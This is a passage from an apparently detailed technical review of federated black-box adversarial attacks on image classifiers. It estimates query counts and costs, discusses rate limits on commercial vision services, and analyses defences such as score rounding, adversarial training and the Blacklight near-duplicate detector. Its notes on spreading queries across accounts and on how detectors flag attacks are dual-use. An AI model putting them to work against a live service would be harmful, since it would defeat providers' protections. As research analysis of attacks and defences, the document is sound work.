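FZooS needed fewer rounds and queries than FedZO, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. All methods slowed down as the clients became more different. At the two lower levels of heterogeneity, FedProx and Type I SCAFFOLD did worse than FedZO, which applies no correction. Type II SCAFFOLD consistently beat Type I, although Type II is an approximation of Type I designed for clients with real gradients. Both results support the argument that an inaccurate correction can do more harm than the disagreement between clients that it is meant to fix.

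FZooS's step directions were closer to the joint gradient with five additional queries per update than the other methods' were with 20 in a direct comparison. They became less accurate during the round as the clients moved away from their data. More local updates usually reduced the number of rounds, but by less than the increase in local work.

FZooS's adaptive correction also did worse than a correction held fixed during the round in one case, with only 1,000 random features and the most heterogeneous clients. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features, which made the shared surrogate inaccurate over many local updates. The attack used 10,000 features, but its perturbation also had more than three times as many values, so it is unclear how accurate its shared surrogates were.

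### Results of the attack

Shu and colleagues plot the attack's success rates as curves and describe only the ranking of the algorithms in words. They report that FZooS succeeded in fewer rounds than the other algorithms on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, at each level of heterogeneity and for each number of local updates they tried, and that it saved substantially on queries on CIFAR-10. They do not quantify how success changed with P or with the number of local updates, so their text supports a claim about which algorithm is faster but can't be used to estimate how much differences between networks protect against a shared perturbation.

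Each success rate comes from 15 images, so one image is worth 6.7 percentage points. If an attack succeeds on ten of the 15, the rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 85%. Comparing two algorithms on the same images is more precise than comparing two separate rates, but the gap must still be large to be statistically significant. If FZooS succeeded on five images where FedZO failed, and FedZO succeeded on none where FZooS failed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Six such images, a lead of 40 percentage points, would be needed to get below the usual 5% threshold.

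Testing more images would not remove all the uncertainty, because the images in a run share the same ten networks. Another ten networks with other classes might be easier or harder to fool together. Shu and colleagues report the average and spread over five independent runs for a different experiment, but they mention no repeats for the attack. The consistent ranking across two datasets and several settings is therefore better evidence than any single curve. This ranking makes it fairly likely that FZooS needs fewer rounds in this set-up, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

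The comparison is harder to judge because the description of the attack does not give the other algorithms' number of random directions or probing distance, which both strongly affect the quality of their estimates. Too few directions would make SCAFFOLD's correction harmful, for the reason given above, and would make FZooS look better.

All ten networks in a run also share one design, while separate organisations would probably choose different ones. Their models would more often recognise the same classes but differ in training data, design or starting weights. Training ten such networks on all the classes would separate the effects of heterogeneity from the side effects of P. Testing the finished perturbation on an eleventh network would then show whether the clients had found a common weakness or only one specific to their ten models.

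### Later experiments

There seems to be no independent replication of this attack as of October 2026, nor any newer federated test that clearly uses different networks. Shu, Lin and colleagues (2024) presented FZooS again in *Heterogeneous Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Gradient Surrogates*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The abstract describes the same method and no new attack.

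The newer attacks described earlier do not fill this gap. It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues' sphere experiment uses different models, while Wang and colleagues' serverless experiment and Dang and Li's experiment each use a single classifier. Dang and Li also omit FZooS from their table of representative federated methods and from their experiments. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) tests ZoAR, a method that reduces the random error in gradient estimates. In one setting, ZoAR needed about a sixth as many iterations as ordinary zeroth-order optimisation to fool an MNIST network, but that attack involved a single network and no federation.

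## How many queries the attack needs

With the settings Fang and colleagues published, a FedZO client sends 525 queries each time it updates its copy of the perturbation. They published no query totals, so the FedZO totals given here are calculated from those settings.

### The count for FedZO

For each local update, a client draws b₁ images and b₂ random directions. It queries every image once with the current perturbation and once more for each direction, so an update costs

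b₁ × (b₂ + 1)

queries. With 25 images and 20 directions, that makes 25 × 21 = 525. The client has to keep the 25 replies for the current perturbation and reuse them for all 20 directions. If it queried both points again for every difference, an update would cost 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000 queries. It cannot carry the replies over to its next update, because by then it has moved the perturbation and drawn new images.

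Ten clients that each make 20 local updates send 105,000 queries per round. Assuming the search lasts 100 rounds, they send 10.5 million in total, or 1.05 million per client. This is about 2,100 queries for each of the 4,992 deer photographs. On average, each photograph is used about 100 times, with 21 queries each time.

For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the convergence bound requires 49 times as much sampling, which would raise the total to about 515 million queries.

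The count also excludes the queries needed to measure progress and tune the attack. To find out how many photographs the perturbation currently fools, the clients have to query all 4,992 again, which adds 5% to a round with 20 local updates and 19% to a round with five. Tuning takes more queries. Trying 5, 10, 20 and 50 local updates for 100 rounds each, a simplified version of what Fang and colleagues did, would take 44.6 million. Tuning on a downloaded classifier takes only computing time, but an outsider would have to pay for every failed trial.

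### Rounds and queries

Attack loss falls faster per communication round when clients make more local updates, but a round with 50 local updates uses ten times as many queries as a round with five.

| Local updates per round (H) | Queries per round, ten clients | Rounds possible with 2.625 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26,250 | 100 |
| 10 | 52,500 | 50 |
| 20 | 105,000 | 25 |
| 50 | 262,500 | 10 |

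A comparison at an equal number of queries would set the loss after 100 rounds at H = 5 against the loss after ten rounds at H = 50. Each client has then made 500 updates with the same learning rate, and the runs differ only in whether the server has averaged the results 100 times or ten times. If the two losses were equal, the additional local updates would have reduced communication by nine tenths without requiring more queries. If the loss were higher at H = 50, client drift would have wasted some of the queries. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the plot by rounds, because the curve for H = 50 would fall faster in both.

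The convergence theory predicts that runs with the same total number of queries will reach about the same loss. A run uses N × H × T × b₁(b₂ + 1) queries, only 5% more than the product NHTb₁b₂ in FedZO's bound. The bound is therefore roughly √(d / total queries), whether the queries come from more clients, more local updates or more rounds. Fang and colleagues note that, with the learning rate and the total number of updates HT fixed, clients can reach the same accuracy in fewer rounds by making more updates per round. Their "speedup" is thus a reduction in communication. The prediction is plausible for the deer experiment, at least until the number of local updates becomes very large, because the clients held similar photographs and probably drifted little.

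The experiment on participation has the same problem. With 20 local updates, a round takes 52,500 queries with five clients and 525,000 with fifty, so fifty clients can make only a tenth as many successive updates with the same number of queries. Their average movement is less random, but they would need a learning rate ten times as high to cover the same distance. Fang and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.001 for the attack. Fifty clients could therefore make faster progress than five per round but slower progress per query.

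Comparing algorithms by round can be even more misleading, because some use far more samples per round than others. After T iterations, the theoretical error of ZONE-S, one of the older methods in the deer experiment, is proportional to 1/T, while FedZO's is proportional to 1/√T. But Fang and colleagues point out that the number of samples ZONE-S requires per iteration grows in proportion to T. It therefore uses on the order of T² samples in total, so its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as FedZO's does.

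Shu and colleagues plot the attack's success against both queries and rounds for their ten private networks. Their MNIST plots also vary the number of local updates, which comes closest to the comparison missing for FedZO. However, they use the plots to rank the algorithms and do not discuss which number of local updates needs the fewest queries. Their results on artificial losses suggest a small number, because increasing the local updates usually reduced the rounds by a smaller factor. For example, if doubling the local updates cuts the rounds by a third, the total number of queries rises by a third.

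### Counts for the newer methods

FedZOO and FedVRZO compute each difference from two queries, one on each side of the current perturbation. In FedZOO, an estimate with B images and Q shared directions takes 2BQ queries. In FedVRZO, an estimate with P image-direction pairs takes 2P. With Dang and Li's settings (B = 32, Q = 5 and P = 160), each method needs 320 queries per estimate.

Because FedZOO queries both sides, each estimate takes 320 queries. It would take 32 × 6 = 192 if clients reused one reply per image, as FedZO's clients do. Reusing replies would save nothing in FedVRZO, because each image appears with only one direction and needs two queries either way.

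An FZooS client sends about six queries per local update. Five of these are optional and improve the method's predictions, though Shu and colleagues present it as needing no additional queries. In the comparison of gradient estimates on artificial losses, the other algorithms used 21 queries per update, about 3.5 times as many.

| Method | Queries per estimate | Queries per round, all clients | Queries per run | What the run produces |
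|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedZO, 10 clients, H = 20 | 525 | 105,000 | 10.5 million (100 rounds assumed) | One pattern for 4,992 photographs |
| FedZOO, 5 clients, H = 3 | 320 | 4,800 | 1.44 million (300 rounds) | One pattern for one class |
| FedVRZO, 5 clients, H = 3 | 320 | 4,800 | 1.44 million (300 rounds) | One pattern for one class |
| FZooS, 10 clients, H = 10 | about 6 | about 600 | about 60,000 (100 rounds) | One perturbation for one image and ten networks |

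FZooS used about 900,000 queries in total for the 15 images in the experiment. At that rate, 4,992 images would take about 300 million, so the low total does not make FZooS the most efficient way to attack many photographs. FZooS also needs more computation to save queries. A client that keeps its whole history has about 6,000 replies by the end of a search, and an exact prediction then requires solving a system whose matrix has 36 million entries. The work grows with the cube of the number of replies.

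Dang and Li's results suggest that a shared pattern may need far fewer queries than the assumed 10.5 million. FedZOO and FedVRZO had reduced the average margin on test photographs to less than 1.9 by round 50, after 240,000 queries. A class has at most 5,000 training photographs, so this is about 50 queries per photograph. FedZO with ten clients and 20 local updates would use 240,000 queries in just over two rounds. However, it is unclear how many photographs the patterns had fooled by round 50 or how visible the patterns were.

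Dang and Li compare their methods with older ones only by round and do not state how many queries the older methods used per gradient estimate. If their version of FedZO kept its original 525 queries per estimate and made three local updates, it used 7,875 queries per round, against 4,800 for the new methods. The new methods' lead would then be larger per query than per round. If FedZO used far fewer queries, part of that lead would come from the new methods' additional queries. The same uncertainty affects DZO-SVRG, which needs extra queries for its periodic, more accurate gradient estimates.

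### One attacker, one photograph

Most work on a single attacker has a different goal: finding a separate perturbation for each photograph. In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to choose the steps of such an attack. They tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and a classifier with 82.7% accuracy, using 50 random directions per step. If the attacker queries the current image once and reuses the reply for all 50 directions, each step takes 51 queries. They trained the network on searches of 200 steps, and an attack of that length would take 10,200 queries per photograph.

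Ruan and colleagues also plot the loss by iteration, but they gave every method the same number of directions per iteration, so the methods rank the same by number of queries. The trained network lowered the loss faster than three hand-designed methods published between 2013 and 2019, including one from the original ZOO paper.

This advantage does not account for the queries used in training. Training requires gradients of the attack loss, and when these are unavailable, Ruan and colleagues suggest estimating them one pixel value at a time. For CIFAR-10, this takes 6,144 queries per gradient, or about 1.2 million for a single search of 200 steps. The same number would be enough for ordinary attacks on 120 photographs. An attacker who can train on a network of their own avoids these queries, though the network may then be less suited to the real target.

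Finding a shared pattern takes many queries, but adding it to another photograph takes none. At 10,200 queries per photograph, separate attacks on all 4,992 deer photographs would take about 51 million queries, nearly five times the assumed total for FedZO. The shared search would take fewer queries than separate attacks beyond about 1,030 photographs, or beyond about 140 if it took only 1.44 million queries, as in Dang and Li's runs. These break-even points assume that the pattern fools the classifier every time. If it worked on 70% of photographs, the first would rise to about 1,470.

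With more efficient attacks on single photographs, the FedZO search would have to cover more photographs before it saved queries. If ZoAR's roughly sixfold reduction in iterations on an MNIST network carried over to CIFAR-10 with the same number of queries per iteration, attacking one photograph would take about 1,700 queries. The assumed FedZO search would then match separate attacks in total queries only at about 6,200 photographs, which is more than all the deer photographs in CIFAR-10.

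An attack that makes a separate perturbation for each photograph can exploit that photograph's particular weaknesses, so the perturbation is usually fainter. A pattern shared across photographs must work with different backgrounds and poses, but it reveals a more general weakness in the classifier. Needing fewer queries for one kind of attack is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is better for the other.

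### One party with all the photographs

It is fairer to compare federation with a single party that holds all the photographs and wants one pattern for them. *Obtaining Lower Query Complexities through Lightweight Zeroth-Order Proximal Gradient Algorithms* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for this type of problem by the number of function evaluations they need. In an attack, each evaluation is one query. In the paper's formulas, n is the number of functions being averaged, here one per photograph, and ε is the length of the gradient remaining at the end.

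| Method | Order of the query count | With n = 4,992, d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RSPGF (2016), one party | d/ε⁴ | 31 million |
| FedZO (2022), federated | d/ε⁴ | 31 million |
| PROX-ZO-SPIDER (2019), one party | the smaller of d√n/ε² and d/ε³ | 3.1 million |
| Gu and colleagues, one party | (n + d)/ε² | 0.8 million |

The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it gives only rough proportions. FedZO's guarantee requires the same order of queries as a single-party method published six years earlier. Later single-party methods need fewer queries in theory because they reduce random variation in their estimates.

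Like DZO-SVRG, the better methods make most estimates with few queries and correct them with an occasional full estimate over all the photographs. Earlier versions made the full estimate one pixel value at a time. For the deer photographs, this would take 4,992 × 6,144 queries, or about 31 million, which is three times the assumed total for FedZO. Gu and colleagues instead use one random direction per photograph, which takes just under 10,000 queries. The random directions leave an error that does not disappear with more steps, so the researchers switch to PROX-ZO-SPIDER when progress becomes too slow. They report that their methods also needed far fewer queries in black-box attack experiments.

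The proofs for these methods assume a smooth loss, which the attack loss is not, so the theoretical advantage may be smaller in practice. The methods don't depend on having many parties, so a single party with all the photographs can also use them to reduce the total number of queries.

### What federation saves

When all clients attack the same classifier, federation divides the queries among them but does not reduce the total number needed. A single party with all 4,992 photographs could sort them into ten piles, run FedZO's client procedure on each pile and average the results as the server does. It would send the same 10.5 million queries and find the same pattern. A single party can copy any federated search in this way, so federation never needs fewer queries than the best search by one party. The single party also has more options, since it can average after every update without communication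 and can choose its photographs from the whole collection.

Ten clients that cooperate need fewer queries than ten that each search alone. According to FedZO's bound, a lone client needs ten times as many updates as ten cooperating clients to get the same guarantee, because it can't average its estimates with those of others. It would therefore send about 10.5 million queries, and ten such clients would send 105 million. Each client's pattern would also be fitted to only about 499 photographs. This saving is only theoretical so far, but it is the relevant one in the hospital example.

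Federation also lets clients take part without sharing their photographs, though their uploads may reveal something about them, and it splits the queries among the clients. In the assumed run, each of the ten clients sends 1.05 million queries. If fifty clients split the same total, each would send 210,000, which matters if the classifier's owner charges or limits each user separately.

Having many clients send queries at the same time shortens the search only if the speed of each user's connection is the bottleneck. A client has to finish one local update before it can start the next, so 100 rounds of 20 updates always require 2,000 successive steps. Within each step, each client's 525 queries are almost independent, so a single party could send all 5,250 queries of a ten-client step at once if the classifier accepted them.

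The query count also weakens the case for local updates when the classifier runs on a remote server. In a round with 20 updates, a client sends 10,500 altered images to the classifier and uploads one perturbation, which has as many values as an image. Uploading a perturbation after every update would add only about 0.2% to the data it sends, because each update already requires sending 525 images. Local updates would therefore save almost no data, though they would still avoid the delay of waiting for the server. They save a larger share of the data when each client has its own copy of the classifier, because the queries then never leave its machine.

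If each client has a different model, adding a client increases the total number of queries instead of splitting the same total among more clients. In the FZooS experiment, each of the ten networks received about 6,000 queries per image, and an eleventh would have added about 6,000 more.

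## What is known about deployed image services and their defences

Researchers have fooled commercial image services with altered images since at least 2018. In those tests, a single attacker worked on one image at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about clients that search together for a shared perturbation.

### Tests on commercial services

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision, Google's image-recognition service, return labels they had chosen (*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, 2018). Like FedZO, their method estimates gradients from replies to randomly altered images. Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested a simpler method, SimBA, on the same service (*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). SimBA picks a pattern at random from a fixed set and uses the confidence scores to decide whether to add it to the image or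 subtract it.

Other attacks needed fewer queries because the attackers developed their perturbations largely on their own networks. This relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per image. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) combines substitute networks with queries, and its attack on Google Cloud Vision succeeded after about 400 queries. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) tests an attack on Imagga's tagging service, using 20 photographs and a limit of 500 queries per image. The attack had a higher success rate than the methods it was compared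 with.

FedZO would use about 2,100 queries per photograph in the run assumed earlier. An attacker who can obtain a network similar to the target can therefore use far fewer queries, at least for single images.

Some services failed without any search. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that changes such as rotation, added noise and removing the colour fooled three of the same four services nearly every time, and Amazon's about half the time. People can easily see such changes, so these results do not show that a faint pattern would have worked. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found weaknesses in the image detectors of major cloud platforms with very few queries.

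All these tests are at least six years old, and the providers may have replaced their models since.

### Why local tests overstate success

An attacker with a downloaded classifier can directly perturb the numbers that enter the network, but an attacker using a cloud service has to upload an image file, which the service decodes and shrinks to the size its network expects. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, argue that many published attacks look stronger than they are because researchers ignored this difference.

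JPEG compression can discard part of a faint perturbation, and shrinking the image can discard more. If a service shrinks a photograph from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 224 × 224 by blending four neighbouring pixels for each new one, about 80% of the original pixels have no effect on the result, so their gradient is zero. Some published attacks used pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, which a real service would reject. FedZO's tanh transform prevents this, but saving the image as a file would usually erase its tiny probes.

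Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 photographs, with at most 1,000 queries each. Two of the attacks succeeded less often when they had to submit ordinary image files. The third, SimBA, succeeded only about 5% of the time either way, so its success rate could not fall much further. The paper describes these as attacks on cloud services, but the target was DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues had built from public networks and ran on rented servers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of file formats and resizing, but does not test a commercial provider's model or monitoring.

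Resizing also creates a problem for a shared perturbation. CIFAR-10 photographs are all the same size, but if clients held photographs of different sizes, the service would shrink the pattern by a different factor in each one.

### Which scores a service returns

The federated attacks assume score access. Commercial services do return scores, but not always the ones the attack loss needs. For example, the AWS documentation for Amazon's image service Rekognition shows a photograph labelled "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562%.

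Four decimals of a percentage are precise enough to show the change of about 0.00002 that a FedZO probe typically causes. But the three labels are not mutually exclusive, because a tulip is also a flower and a plant. If "tulip" is the true class, the highest-scoring other label has the same score, so the margin is zero before the attack begins. Under FedZO's loss, the photograph would already count as misclassified, and the clients would have no reason to alter it. The attack on Imagga handled a similar list of labels by aiming instead to push the three highest original labels off the list.

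Services may also leave out low scores. According to MetaCPAN's *Paws::Rekognition::DetectLabels*, the documentation for a third-party Rekognition tool, the service omits labels below 55% confidence unless the user sets another minimum. If a score is omitted, an attacker cannot measure how it changes as the image changes.

Partial scores seem to help attackers less than expected. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and adapted existing methods to services that return scores only for the top few classes. Their versions were the best available for that setting but still did worse than attacks that use labels alone. This reflects how little researchers had worked on partial scores. It does not mean that returning them makes a service safer, because an attacker can always ignore them.

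There is less evidence on whether a service's replies stay stable. Wu and colleagues give response times of 0.5 to 2 seconds, so an attack with 400 queries takes between three and 13 minutes. Its success shows that the model stayed constant enough for that long, but a shared search could take days.

### Price and speed

Wu and colleagues put the price of a commercial service at about $1 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the assumed FedZO search of 10.5 million queries would cost about $10,500, and one of Dang and Li's searches about $1,440. A company could afford either sum, and perhaps a determined individual could too. The 515 million queries estimated for images of 224 × 224 pixels would cost about $515,000.

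Google Cloud allows 1,800 label requests per minute by default. At that rate, the 10.5 million queries would take about four days, and the 515 million more than six months. The limit applies to each project, so ten clients with separate projects could finish the smaller search in about ten hours. AWS applies Rekognition's limits per account, according to *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*. Customers of both companies can ask for higher limits, though Google requires a justification and reviews the request.

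Wu and colleagues found that sending queries for different images at the same time made their attacks about five times faster on average, without noticeably changing the success rate or the number of queries. This agrees with the earlier calculation that dividing a search among clients saves time but not queries. The speed-up depended on how many machines the service had available to answer.

It is unclear whether commercial providers check their query logs for attacks. Google Cloud's quota page gives fairness and protection against overload as the reasons for its limits, and does not mention adversarial queries. AWS calls label detection a "stateless" operation, but that describes the interface and doesn't show whether AWS analyses its logs.

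An attacker who has the model on their own device faces no query fees, rate limits or monitoring. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps the weights encrypted but lets the device's owner query the model without limit. Apart from an authorised test, this deployment probably best fits the assumptions of the federated papers.

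### Hiding, rounding and blurring the scores

A provider can make gradient estimates harder by returning less information. Suppose a client probes at a distance of μ = 0.001 and the true class's score falls from 0.7012 to 0.7008. The client estimates a slope of −0.0004 / 0.001 = −0.4. If the service rounds scores to two decimals, both replies are 0.70 and the estimated slope is zero.

Occasionally the change crosses a rounding border. If the score falls from 0.7052 to 0.7048, the replies are 0.71 and 0.70, and the estimated slope is −10, which is 25 times too steep. Borders are 0.01 apart, so a change of 0.0004 crosses one about 4% of the time, and the estimate is zero otherwise. Over many photographs with different scores, the estimates average out to the correct slope, so rounding makes a shared search much noisier but doesn't remove all the information. With FedZO's typical change of 0.00002,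 only about one of a client's 500 differences per estimate would be nonzero.

Random noise has a similar effect. If a service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score, the noise in the difference between two replies is about 35 times as large as a change of 0.0004. A client would have to average about 1,250 pairs of replies to make the noise as small as the change. Ordinary users would hardly notice, because noise of this size rarely changes which class has the highest score.

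Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. The claim appears in an overview of attack types, and they report no measurement to support it. The arithmetic supports it for FedZO as published, though a larger probing distance would partly offset the truncation or noise.

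Returning only labels, without scores, does not stop attacks designed for labels. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of five attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. NES needed a median of 1,961 queries per image with scores and 6,447 with labels alone, while HopSkipJump, which is designed for labels, needed 957. Label-only replies would defeat the federated algorithms in their current form, but would not protect a service against an attacker who used an algorithm designed for labels.

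### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model's owner generates adversarial images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Unlike restrictions on the output, this changes how the classifier responds to a perturbation, so it can help regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training protected models against perturbations transferred from substitute networks, a finding relevant to the cheapest attacks on commercial services. They also note that nearly all defences against attackers with full access to the model, including adversarial training, have proved vulnerable to later attacks. A client with only black-box access is a weaker attacker, so those failures do not show how well adversarial training would work against FedZO.

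Adversarial training would probably force the clients to use a stronger perturbation. With confidence scores, however, the distortion penalty in FedZO's loss outweighs the benefit of changing every colour value by more than about five brightness steps. If adversarial training made the classifier resist smaller changes, the perturbation with the lowest loss would fool it on few or no photographs. The clients could give distortion less weight in the loss, but the perturbation would then be easier to see.

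### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Estimating a gradient requires several queries with nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom send. Stateful detection therefore stores information about past queries and flags new ones that closely resemble them.

Blacklight, a detector by Li and colleagues, first rounds pixel values in steps of 50 out of 255, so that faint changes mostly vanish. It then treats the image as one list of numbers and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 runs for a CIFAR-10 photograph. It hashes each run with a secret random value to produce a code that an outsider can neither predict nor reverse. Blacklight keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query if more than 25 of its codes match the fingerprint of an earlier query.

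Such a system would recognise FedZO's queries very easily. FedZO's probes change a typical pixel value so little that it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of crossing one of Blacklight's rounding borders. In most probes, none of the 3,072 values would cross a border, so the fingerprint would be identical to that of the unprobed image. A client sends each photograph 21 times per update, so Blacklight should flag the second query and nearly all later ones. If the service refused to answer flagged queries, the client would have only one function value per photograph and could not compute the differences it needs. These estimates are calculated from published settings and have not been tested by experiment here.

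The measured results come from single-party attacks on models that Li and colleagues ran themselves. They tested five attacks on four tasks, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. The Blacklight detector caught every attack before it succeeded, usually within two to seven queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. They ran each attack 100 times on CIFAR-10, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Later studies found that attackers who adapt to a particular detector can sometimes evade it.

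Detectors also have to avoid flagging ordinary users. Li and colleagues report that Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images, but they measured this on standard test collections, which contain few near-duplicates. A security camera sends many almost identical frames, so Lee and colleagues' detector also checks how the confidence scores change over time. An attacker, unlike a camera, chooses new queries based on earlier replies, which leaves a detectable relationship between successive scores.

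Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of at most 6% on mixtures of harmless and adversarial queries, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. A 6% false positive rate is still high for a busy service. If one in 10,000 query sequences were an attack, it would produce about 600 false alarms for every real one. This favours a mild response, such as rejecting individual queries, over banning accounts. The four attacks behind the main result search for a perturbation of a single image, so it is uncertain whether the second check would flag the scores from a shared search.

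### Queries from many accounts

Limiting the number of queries per account is less effective against a group that splits queries among its members. Splitting them does not weaken a detector that compares queries across accounts, because the same images still reach the same database.

Li and colleagues partly measured this. They compared Blacklight with a 2019 detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. The older detector clears its memory after each detection, on the assumption that the provider will ban the account and end the attack. In the experiment, the attacker continued after each rejection, as someone with more accounts could. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

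| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Successful attacks, 2019 detector | Successful attacks, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| ECO, with scores | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, labels only | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |

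Both systems detected an attack in progress. Blacklight kept its records and could keep rejecting queries, while the older detector relied on a ban, and a persistent attacker could continue despite it.

Li and colleagues tested how many queries Blacklight needs to detect an attack. They kept only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries, to imitate more efficient future attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks every time and the fifth 89% of the time. With only ten, it was less reliable for some attacks. Lee and colleagues also use partial sequences, to represent an attacker who divides queries among accounts. Neither approach involves several clients that hold different images and exchange updates through a server.

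Splitting the work among clients in the published federated attacks does not split up the sequences of near-duplicate queries that can reveal an attack. When all clients attack one classifier, each holds its own photographs, so all the near-duplicates of a given photograph come from the same client. Even a detector that examines each account separately would therefore see them. When each client queries a different model, the owner of that model receives the client's full sequence of queries, about 6,000 per image in the FZooS experiment. These conclusions follow from how the algorithms distribute images and models, and no experiment cited here has tested them.

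### Defended models, larger images and real incidents

None of the federated attack papers described earlier reports testing a defended classifier or a live commercial service. Fang and colleagues, Dang and Li, and Shu and colleagues all attacked small images, and none used a large current vision model. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Fang and colleagues and of Dang and Li were also less accurate than the one Li and colleagues defended in 2020, which reached 91.5%. Other papers may report federated tests under harder conditions.

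Li and colleagues' undefended runs give some idea of how image size affects a single attacker. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet raised the median number of queries from 1,961 to 10,213 for NES with scores, from 760 to 3,066 for ECO and from 957 to 12,625 for HopSkipJump. The ImageNet images had 49 times as many values, but the attacks needed only four to 13 times as many queries. FedZO's convergence bound, which requires 49 times as many queries, may therefore be too pessimistic, though the networks and the number of classes also differed.

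The attacks on commercial services described above were all tests by researchers, and none of the works cited documents a criminal or other real-world use of a federated black-box attack. This is weak evidence that no real-world attack has happened, because a provider might not publish an attack it discovered, and might never notice one if it did not compare queries.
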